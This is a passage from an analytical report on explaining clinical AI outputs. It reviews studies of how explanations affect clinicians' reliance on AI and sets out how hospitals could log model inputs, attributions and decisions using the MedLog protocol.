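| Fairness | Steps to prevent bias, and whether this person received equitable treatment | Mostly the model's documents |
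| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | The model's documents, with accuracy at this score in the record |
| Impact | What the decision could mean for the person and for society | The conversation with the clinician, and the hospital's impact assessment |

In line with the responsibility type, a ninth field could name the role or team that can arrange a human review, because a patient who spots a wrong input needs somewhere to send the correction.

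Fairness is harder to show for one patient. The ICO suggests testing whether a similar person of a different ethnicity or gender would have received the same result. That test works only if the model has ethnicity or gender as an input. Otherwise the result can't change, even when another input, such as postcode, stands in for them.

The ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis* applies the six types to a neural network that looks for tumours in scans. The healthcare organisation in the example prioritises rationale, impact, responsibility, and safety and performance, because the diagnosis could be a matter of life and death and patients will want to know whom to ask. Data and fairness come second, partly because the inputs are biological rather than social, although the example still mentions the risk of unrepresentative data. A clinician explains the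 four priority types face to face and provides a printed or emailed copy. The patient receives the other two on paper, by email or through an app.

The radiologist in this example receives a probability and a map of the suspicious area, and passes them to the oncologist with the system's performance figures. The doctors then show the patient the highlighted scan and say how confident they are in the result, given the other clinical evidence. Stating their confidence is probably the most useful step, because the highlighting is persuasive but nearly identical maps can accompany very different conclusions. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph for which the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

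The ICO's order of priority wouldn't suit every system. A hospital explaining a deterioration alert should put the patient's data first, because a lactate result more than four hours old may be the main reason to doubt the score.

### OncoFlow and the problem of too much detail

Participants in the MHRA workshop considered a more complicated system, OncoFlow, which suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from the patient's records, and a second matches those facts to possible treatments. The system combines language models with rule-based extraction and draws on sources such as national guidelines, clinical trials and lists of approved drugs. Participants discussed three ways of explaining it.

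An explainability statement is a plain-language written summary of how the system makes decisions. Participants thought current statements often include too little about how people will interpret or use the information, and suggested that the MHRA could endorse a standard template. The statement describes OncoFlow in general, so it can't serve as the rationale for one patient's treatment.

The workshop used the term "model reasoning" for an explanation that sets out the steps from the patient's data to the recommendation, rather like a flowchart. A clinician can look for a doubtful step instead of accepting or rejecting the whole result. Participants expected this to take time at first but to become less of a burden as teams got used to the tool.

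Participants also discussed quantitative methods such as SHAP. The workshop's sample chart showed how the wording of clinical reports affected the facts the AI extracted, so it explained the extraction, not the choice of treatment. Some participants worried that statistical factors might not match clinical reasoning and noted that SHAP itself needs explaining.

For a two-stage system like OncoFlow, the steps are probably the most useful thing to log, because an error in an early step carries into the later ones. If the first model misreads a tumour's stage, the second may correctly apply the guideline for that mistaken stage, and everything after the misreading will look sound. A hospital should therefore store each extracted fact with the passage it came from.

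Participants agreed that the reasoning must list any omissions in the data sources, so that clinicians can judge whether the information is complete before they act. A system that uses only the health record may miss a patient's home circumstances or preferences, which doctors usually learn by talking to the patient. Some participants proposed a patient diary to bring patients' views into the meetings where specialists agree on treatment.

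They also warned that too much information may lower people's confidence in a system, while too little may lead to blind trust or misreading. They suggested a short summary with the option to open further detail. The workshop collected opinions and didn't measure these effects, but the suggestion fits a log well, since the hospital can store everything and show each reader a part of it.

### One record, four readers

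| Reader | What they want to know | What they need from the alert record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did the model go wrong, and how can we fix it? | Model version, all 31 inputs and contributions, and any values the software filled in |
| Clinician | Does this fit my patient, and should I act? | Main factors, age of the inputs, gaps and known limits |
| Patient | What does this mean for me, and whom can I ask? | The two spoken sentences, the other options and a contact |
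| Regulator | Is the system safe across all its patients? | Many records together, with versions and outcomes |

A regulator learns little from one alert, but with 6,000 records logged over three months it could count how many alerts relied on a lactate result more than 12 hours old, or compare false alarms before and after a software update. Both analyses require every record to use the same fields and units, which is difficult with free text.

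Patients are the readers most likely to receive the wrong material. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and argues that more technical detail is unlikely to help because overloaded patients tend to defer to the doctor. Ankolekar suggests including the recommendation, the decision it concerns, the system's confidence, its relevant limitations and the alternatives. The two spoken sentences above omit the limitations and alternatives, so the doctor would have to add them if the patient had a choice to make. Ankolekar would judge an explanation by whether patients can answer questions about these points afterwards, which is a stricter test than whether they were given a leaflet.

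### Whether a single decision needs an explanation

Some people dispute that hospitals need explanations of individual AI outputs. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend over time.

Those who argue against requiring explainability point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work. McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, argue that a doctor using AI likewise needs to know how well the tool works, in which patients and under what conditions. *“Just” accuracy?* summarises the argument of the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy first for similar reasons. If an opaque model finds more cases of sepsis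 than a readable one, insisting on the readable one could lead to more deaths.

Explanations of single outputs may also be too unreliable for this purpose. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that these methods can help people understand a model in aggregate but not judge one result. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarise the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the individual, so they fall back on unwarranted intuition. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" in a 2021 article reported in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros ‘not what they appear’*. McCradden and Stedman add that no current method has been shown to reveal how a model reached a specific patient's prediction, and they cite experiments in which explanations made clinicians' decisions worse when the AI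 was wrong.

McCradden and Stedman expect courts to ask whether a doctor acted reasonably on all the available evidence. They imagine two patients whom a model rates equally ready to go home. One lives near a well-resourced hospital, while the other lives in a rural area, has poor insurance and tends not to seek help. A wrong prediction would be more dangerous for the second patient, and no explanation of the score would reveal that. Because the doctor's knowledge of the patient is what matters, McCradden and Stedman want doctors to document their own reasons thoroughly.

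Some evidence suggests that the public would accept this. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a study of two citizens' juries, found that jurors favoured accuracy over explainability more strongly in healthcare than in other settings. The choice of witnesses may account for part of this result, because those in the healthcare scenarios would be directly affected by the decisions, including a kidney patient waiting for a donor, while those in the other scenarios would use the systems.

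The comparison with drugs has a weakness. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen point out that a drug's effect usually carries over from a trial to other hospitals, whereas a model's accuracy may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many eye photographs unusable for a model that had outperformed specialists during development. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem of data and testing, which openness about the model's development can expose without explaining each output. They seem right about the lighting, but a hospital can't test in advance for every unusual patient.

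The objection from Ghassemi and colleagues also applies more strongly to images than to patient records. A highlighted patch of pixels has no fixed meaning, as Cinà and colleagues note, but a glucose value does. If the attribution suggests the model treated a worrying blood result as harmless, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the score. Cinà and colleagues also argue that a hospital can demand both validation and explanation rather than choose between them.

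Validation helps patients least when they want to contest a decision. Hearing that the model is right 90% of the time doesn't help a patient who is refused an urgent referral, but they may have a good case if they learn that it used an oxygen level of 98% when theirs was 91%. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate care, and the language model that advises on emergency referrals comes close to doing this.

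Investigators face a similar problem after an error. Ibrahim and Hudson describe a hypothetical case in which a 58-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department tired and mildly confused. An AI triage system rates her as low risk for sepsis, and hours later she develops septic shock. The model relied heavily on heart rate, which her beta-blockers had kept down. The investigators can't find out why the system gave so little weight to her confusion, because the supplier won't disclose how the model works. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that this undermines the UK's duty of candour, which obliges healthcare providers to tell patients the truth about safety incidents.

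The legal part of that argument is weaker than the practical part. The duty doesn't require certainty, so the hospital could probably comply by admitting that it doesn't know. But it still wouldn't know whether the next patient on beta-blockers faced the same danger. To find out, it could run the same model version on the woman's stored inputs with a faster heart rate, even if nobody had logged an attribution. It would need the supplier's cooperation and would have to have kept the inputs of patients who never triggered an alert.

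The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the factors that influenced the output. McCradden and Stedman want the clinician's reason and good evidence that the tool works. Blackman and Veerapen expect doctors to compare their patient with the people in the training data, which doctors can do only if someone has recorded the model's limits. A hospital that distrusts its attributions can still complete most of the other fields, and should mark the factors as unverified instead of leaving out the whole rationale.

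Rudin would avoid this disputed field by using models that people can read directly. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. It may also predict the model's results from different information than the model uses. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

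Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. Three simple rules based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while being able to read the model helped the team find and correct errors in the data. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as a conventional clinical score.

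This is a strong reason to try a readable model first for the invented hospital's deterioration alert. The reason is weaker for the X-ray reader, because Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages with images and that readability is harder to define there. No readable substitute exists for the language model. Even a perfectly readable deterioration score would need most of the other fields, because the formula can't show that the lactate result was four hours old or why the doctor called intensive care.

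## Whether explanations help clinicians decide

Most clinicians say they want explanations for medical AI recommendations, but explanations don't reliably improve their decisions. Explanations improved diagnoses in some experiments, made no difference in others, and in a few led clinicians to follow wrong advice more often.

These studies also measure different outcomes. Accuracy is the share of decisions that clinicians get right with the AI's help. Trust is usually a questionnaire rating, and speed is how quickly clinicians decide. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can raise accuracy, trust and speed while making clinicians worse at rejecting the AI's errors, because following the AI more often helps on average if it is usually right.

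### What clinicians say they want

Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, surveyed 287 people in Romania. Of these, 87.8% would not trust an AI recommendation whose reasoning they couldn't verify, and 84.3% rated clear explanations at least 8 out of 10 for importance. The same share wanted a legal duty to tell patients when AI contributes to a treatment decision.

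The sample was not random, and only 52.6% of respondents were dental professionals. The rest were lawyers, forensic physicians, healthcare administrators and patient representatives. Only a quarter had attended a course or conference on AI, and fewer than half were familiar with AI-based healthcare devices, so the answers probably reflect expectations of AI more than experience with it.

Clinicians ask for evidence of reliability as well as explanations. In interviews reported in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians wanted error rates and proper validation, and one radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

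Clinicians tend to rate explanations favourably. In an earlier study of sepsis treatment that Haas and colleagues describe, clinicians rated the AI as more useful when they saw which features its recommendation was based on. They found comparisons with alternative treatments especially persuasive, but a persuasive explanation helps the patient only if the recommendation is right.

### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

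Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a heat map explaining each AI prediction. For three of the six cases with AI, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

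| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave about a third of the loss.

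Some of the heat maps clearly showed the model relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit from such a map, a clinician had to notice that the colour lay over bone, work out that the model was responding to age, and discard its prediction.

Later imaging studies have found small benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies at low risk of bias.

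*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a more encouraging result. It compared how well 76 dermatologists did using AI with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of how well they identified melanomas and harmless moles, was 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% without. The difference was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

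The wider literature is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations lowered trust when the advice was wrong. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only three used language models.

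### Reasons written by a language model

A language model's stated reasoning might make errors easier to spot than a coloured patch does, but most trials of these models can't show whether the reasoning helps, because they compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites pooled evidence that clinicians with a language model diagnose better on average than those without one, although the effects vary and publication bias may inflate them. It also cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from the AI's explanation rather than its answer.

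Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did separate them in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

| What radiologists saw | How often the model was right | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
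|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. This is probably the strongest experimental evidence for showing doctors a language model's reasoning.

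Part of the gain may have come from the model being right more often rather than from clinicians judging better. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and that one extra correct answer could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant effect.

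The paper concludes that visible reasoning helps doctors judge whether the AI is right. Its figures on reliance give this limited support, because radiologists followed a wrong AI diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as without it. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% if it was incorrect. They don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely.

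*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from AI that combines several types of data, found a similar pattern. Written explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

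The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians to diagnose rare blood diseases, first alone, then with ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally with the model's reasoning. Less experienced physicians became more accurate, while specialists did not improve significantly. When the model had missed the correct diagnosis, physicians often did no better than before, or did worse, even after reading its reasoning.

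### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

An explanation can make doctors rely more on a wrong answer if they treat its presence as a sign that the answer is sound. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions unaided, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own.

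Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. When they disagreed with the model, their response depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the model.

| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
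| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept their answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The study also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have switched to it for that reason and also rated the cited passages generously. A causal effect is still plausible because a passage can concern the right disease without establishing the answer, and a busy reader may not notice the difference. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation because it makes the answer look verifiable.

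Suppose these rates applied to the invented hospital's language model, and the citations caused the difference. In one quarter, the doctors and the model disagree about 140 referrals, with the model right in 110 and the doctors right in 30. If every answer came with a convincing citation instead of none, doctors would correct about 47 more of their own errors and abandon about 17 more correct decisions, for a net gain of 30. Suppose a faulty update then leaves the model right in only 70 of the 140. With the same citations, doctors would correct about 30 more errors and abandon about 40 more correct decisions, for a net loss of 10. An explanation that only makes doctors more willing to agree therefore does the most harm when the model is often wrong.

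The format of an explanation can add to the problem. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so radiologists may stop looking for a sixth, which could explain why they so often followed a wrong first answer in that format. Step-by-step reasoning has a different weakness because the model writes it to lead to the answer. In the radiology trial, no wrong diagnosis came with correct reasoning, so a doctor could not rely on a mismatch between the two to reveal the error.

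Doctors can also rely too much on AI even when it offers no persuasive reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right, but only 19.8% when later suggestions were wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

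Training doesn't remove the risk either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received deliberately flawed advice on three of six cases scored 14.0 points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, than those who received unaltered advice. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

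Time pressure may worsen over-reliance on AI. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* linked over-reliance to hurried decisions and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. Both are likely when a junior doctor answers an alert at night.

### Designs that might reduce over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into two broad groups. Some designs prompt users to weigh the evidence for themselves, for example by having them commit to a view before they see the AI's. Others give users more information about how reliable the AI is.

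Asking for the clinician's view before showing the AI's is simple and has some support. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) cites *To Trust or to Think*, an earlier study that found such steps can reduce over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions generally. The clinical evidence is less clear. Chanda and colleagues made every physician answer first, yet physicians still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the model was wrong and a citation seemed to support it. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found better performance when clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

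Asking for the doctor's view first also produces a useful record. If a doctor writes "probably not urgent" before the language model recommends an emergency referral, the hospital can later see whether the advice changed the decision and whether the change was right. Without that entry, the hospital cannot tell whether a doctor who agreed with the model deferred to it or reached the same view independently. Asking first would be impractical for a deterioration alert, because the alert is often what brings the doctor to the patient.

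Showing clinicians how uncertain an AI is has produced mixed results. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which it improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they saw how uncertain the AI was, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The study didn't measure whether they caught more errors, and physicians who trust the AI more and review its work faster could easily catch fewer.

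A stronger version of the same idea is to withhold some of the AI's predictions, usually the least certain ones. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a study that randomly assigned clinicians to ordinary AI or to this design. Withholding predictions reduced the negative effects of automation bias overall but increased false negatives, which are missed cases of disease. If the invented hospital adopted this design for its X-ray reader, it would need to display "no AI result" clearly, because a doctor might otherwise take a blank field to mean a normal scan.

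The clinical trials described here didn't directly test showing doctors evidence against the output, though the idea is attractive. For a patient whose score suggests sepsis, the screen might add that the temperature is normal and the lactate result is more than four hours old. The radiology trial showed that a list of alternative diagnoses is not a substitute, because it may not give the doctor any reason to doubt the first one. Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic. They also suggest testing systems that flag weak evidence and require an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer.

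### What to show and what to store

The evidence doesn't justify either filling the bedside screen with explanations to make decisions safer or leaving them out of the log.

For the deterioration alert, the invented hospital could show the risk, how often patients with similar scores deteriorate, the age of the main inputs, any missing information and the known limits that apply to the patient. A doctor can check most of these against the patient or use them to question the score. All 31 contributions could be available at the click of a button. This suggestion is an untested judgement, since most of the experiments concerned diagnosis, often from images, rather than ward alerts.

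The case for showing reasons is stronger for the language model, given the gains that Spitzer and colleagues found. The hospital could ask for the doctor's own view of the referral, then show the advice with short step-by-step reasoning. It should show citations only if someone has checked a sample to see whether the cited passages justify the advice. The hospital could hide the X-ray reader's heat map until the doctor has looked at the plain image.

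Explanations should remain available on request even where the hospital hides them by default. Doctors may need them to question a result, and withholding them completely would be risky under the US and EU rules on reviewable or interpretable outputs.

The hospital could also run its own test, for example by showing the main factors for a randomly chosen half of its alerts and comparing how doctors respond with and without them. It should report the results for true and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure could hide a rise in the number of false alarms that doctors act on.

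A stored explanation can be useful even if it never helped a clinician at the bedside. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a clinician who saw one heat map over an elderly patient's bones might have taken it for a blurred image. A reviewer who compared 200 stored heat maps could notice that the colour repeatedly fell on bone in patients over 80 and suspect that the model was using age. Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, recommend using explanations this way to look for bias and for inputs that stand in for something else, although this works only if the heat maps are faithful.

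Storing more than the doctor sees can mislead investigators. Suppose the log for the 71-year-old patient contains the warning that the model may understate risk in people on beta-blockers, but the screen never displayed it. An investigator could wrongly conclude that the doctor had ignored the warning. The log therefore has to mark which parts of the rationale appeared on the screen and which the doctor opened. If a stored fact would give a reasonable doctor grounds to act differently, the hospital should show it before the doctor decides.

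## Recording the explanation when the decision is made

A hospital should record the reasons for an AI output when the system produces it, because the hospital may not be able to work them out later. In the eight months between the alert and the family's question, the supplier may update the model and the laboratory may correct the patient's results. Even if the model and data stay the same, some explanation methods give a different answer on each run.

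### Why later reconstructions go wrong

Suppose the supplier of the invented hospital's risk score replaces version 3.2 with version 3.3 and withdraws the old one. The hospital could run the patient's results through version 3.3, but the attribution would describe how the new version weighs those results, not why the old one raised an alert.

Corrections to the patient's record can mislead an investigator too. Suppose the laboratory finds the next day that the lactate of 3.8 came from a mislabelled sample and changes it to 1.2. The model worked normally on a wrong input, but anyone who reruns it on the corrected record will get a risk of 0.17, which is below the alert threshold, and may conclude that the software malfunctioned.

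The meaning of a stored number can also change even if nobody edits the number. Noori and colleagues describe how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, switched to a new test kit for a blood enzyme in March 2023. The results drifted from those Clalit had used to train a model of hospitalisation risk. The effect on predictions was small. In a simulation, predicted risk shifted by more than one percentage point for about 1% of patients after 18 months. The effect could be larger for an input with more influence on the predictions, so the log should identify the test method as well as the result.

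Some common explanation methods rely on random sampling. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, samples combinations of inputs. LIME, another attribution method, samples slightly altered copies of the case. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example in which two runs of the same method on the same credit refusal shared none of their top three factors. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this noise by explaining 120 cases repeatedly with nothing changed. It then changed the form of the input data in six planned comparisons. The weight KernelSHAP gave to age moved by more than the noise in all six, but the weight LIME gave to age did so in only two. A hospital that reran LIME after eight months and got a different answer might be seeing only random variation.

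A language model's reasons are harder still to reconstruct. If someone asks a model in September why it recommended an emergency referral in January, it has no access to the computation that produced the advice, so it writes a new account from whatever information it receives in September. Even its answers can vary within a single session. At a San Diego hospital, software that used a language model to answer questions about patients' notes generated seven answers to each question. All seven agreed for 83.6% of patient-question pairs. When the question was whether the patient had already left hospital, the answers disagreed for 36.6% of patients.

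The preprint *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* concludes that medicine should stop expecting identical reruns from language models and instead log how people used them, including the model, version, inputs, settings and human oversight. That seems right, but a hospital still needs to rerun a model to test whether its logged reasons were the real ones.

### How MedLog builds a record

MedLog creates one record each time a person or system runs a model. Each record has nine fields. The invented hospital could fill them in as follows for the 71-year-old patient's alert.

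| MedLog field | Entry for the 14:15 alert |
|---|---|
| Header | Run number, time of the run, time the software fetched the inputs, MedLog version |
| Model instance | Ward deterioration score, version 3.2, with a link to its model card |
| User identity | The scheduled program that runs the score every 15 minutes, and the ward doctor who received the alert |
| Target identity | A code that stands for the patient |
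| Inputs | All 31 values with the time of each measurement. Lactate 3.8 from 09:40. White-cell count missing, so the software used the ward average |
| Internal artifacts | Baseline 0.05 and all 31 contributions. Version and settings of the attribution method. A rerun with a lactate of 1.2 gave 0.17 |
| Outputs shown to people | Risk 0.34, the share of similar patients who deteriorated, the age of the lactate result, the missing white-cell count and the beta-blocker warning. The doctor did not open the list of contributions |
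| Outcomes | Antibiotics started. Intensive care review requested at 14:40 |
| User feedback | Alert accepted. Crackles at the right lung base and a new need for oxygen suggest pneumonia with sepsis. Entered at 14:46 |

MedLog has separate fields for internal artifacts and displayed outputs, so an investigator can see that the hospital stored 31 contributions but the doctor saw none of them. It has no dedicated field for the clinician's reason. The outcomes field is for what happened next, and user feedback is mainly for ratings and comments that help improve the model. The example puts the reason under feedback, but a hospital that does this should label the reason clearly, because complaints such as "alert was annoying" would otherwise be mixed with clinical reasons such as "probable pneumonia".

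The software writes the nine fields in stages. When the run starts, it sends a message containing the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages add the artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback as they become available. If the model crashes at 14:15:01, the first message still shows that a run began and which inputs it received, whereas a system that logged only finished alerts would have no record of the failure.

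The messages form one record only if they share an identifier. The *MedLog API Specification*, from Zitnik Lab, one of the Harvard groups behind the protocol, requires every message to have an event number, a time and a protocol version. A run number, which stays the same throughout one run, is optional, and so is the number of the earlier event that a message expands on. Software could therefore send a valid message that contains an explanation but nothing linking it to an alert. A hospital can avoid this by making the run number compulsory.

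The internal artifacts field is optional, so a hospital can fill it in for every case, for a random sample, only for risky cases, or for a while after a major update. Noori and colleagues also allow a minimal version of MedLog, with only the header, model and outputs, for places with little infrastructure. This version omits both the inputs and the reasons, so nobody could reconstruct the explanation from the record alone. It may be the only realistic start for a small clinic, but a hospital that wants rationales has to require them in its own policy.

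### What four deployments recorded

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog on four systems that were already running or on trial.

| Site and system | Days | Patients | Records | Explanations in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern: alerts for organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 | Importance scores for the model's inputs |
| Ho Chi Minh City: alerts for worsening tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 | None reported from the model, but clinicians annotated 1,105 records |
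| San Diego: sepsis quality reports | 89 | 60 | 3,766 | Probably the language model's step-by-step reasoning |
| New York: predictions of missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | None reported |

Only Bern clearly logged explanations from the model. The San Diego software prompted its model to reason step by step and produced records with an artifacts field, so it probably kept the reasoning, but Noori and colleagues don't say so. None of their published findings relied on a logged explanation. The deployments show that hospitals can log AI use on a large scale, but they provide little evidence about whether logged reasons are useful.

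The log's other fields were useful on their own. Intensive care staff in Bern had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms came in the first hour. Patients who later developed circulatory or respiratory failure had about as many early alarms as those who stayed stable, so the early alarms did little to distinguish them. The team stopped sending alerts to doctors during that hour. A hospital that adopts such a rule should keep logging the suppressed alerts, or a patient who deteriorates in the first hour will look like one the model missed.

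The Bern log also showed that patients' risk scores fell as their laboratory results got older. The developers had expected some effect like this, but earlier tests had found only a minor one because they excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing. The problem was visible in the log because it recorded every prediction, made every five minutes, along with the age of each laboratory result.

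In Ho Chi Minh City, by contrast, the software created a record only when the model's probability passed 50%. The log showed that alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering, probably because the training data included few recovering patients. But it didn't include the model's predictions for any patient who got worse without an alert.

In the New York log, the model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so a random sample of 1 in 1,000 records would have included about two of them.

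### Storing explanations or recomputing them

A hospital can store each explanation or store enough to reproduce it. Reproducing it requires the exact inputs, the same model file, the code that prepared the data, the reference group behind the baseline, and the attribution method with its settings and random seed. The hospital should also store a digital fingerprint of each component. A version number may not be enough, because a supplier could change how the software fills in missing values without renumbering the model.

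Recomputing an explanation is safest when the method gives the same answer every time. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP does this for logistic regression, provided the model is unchanged. If a supplier retrains the model, the explanation may change even if the model's accuracy doesn't. For KernelSHAP or LIME, a saved random seed would let the hospital reproduce the original numbers but wouldn't make them more reliable. The hospital would do better to run the method several times when the decision is made and store every result, so that a reader can see whether lactate always ranked first.

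Storage space is hardly a reason to leave anything out of the records for the invented hospital's risk score. At 8 bytes per number, the 31 contributions for each of 6,000 alerts take up about 1.5 megabytes a quarter. Storing them for all 2,592,000 scores would take about 640 megabytes. Heat maps are larger. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and one byte per pixel, 3,000 of them would need about 3 gigabytes before compression. Encryption, indexing and backups add to these figures, and computing an attribution for every score may cost more than storing it.

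The hospital should therefore store the explanation for all 10,000 high-risk decisions, together with the inputs and model needed for a rerun. For scores that trigger no alert, the inputs and the result are enough. An investigator can compute an attribution later for the few patients who deteriorated without an alert, as long as the hospital still has the model. Purchase contracts should require the supplier to keep old model versions available, because a hospital that uses a language model over the internet usually has no copy.

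Storing a pointer to the patient's record instead of the data saves space and limits the number of copies. Bern did this by pointing to cells in its database. A pointer is safe only if the database keeps old values. Otherwise, it will lead to the corrected lactate of 1.2 instead of the 3.8 the model used.

### Logging everything or taking a sample

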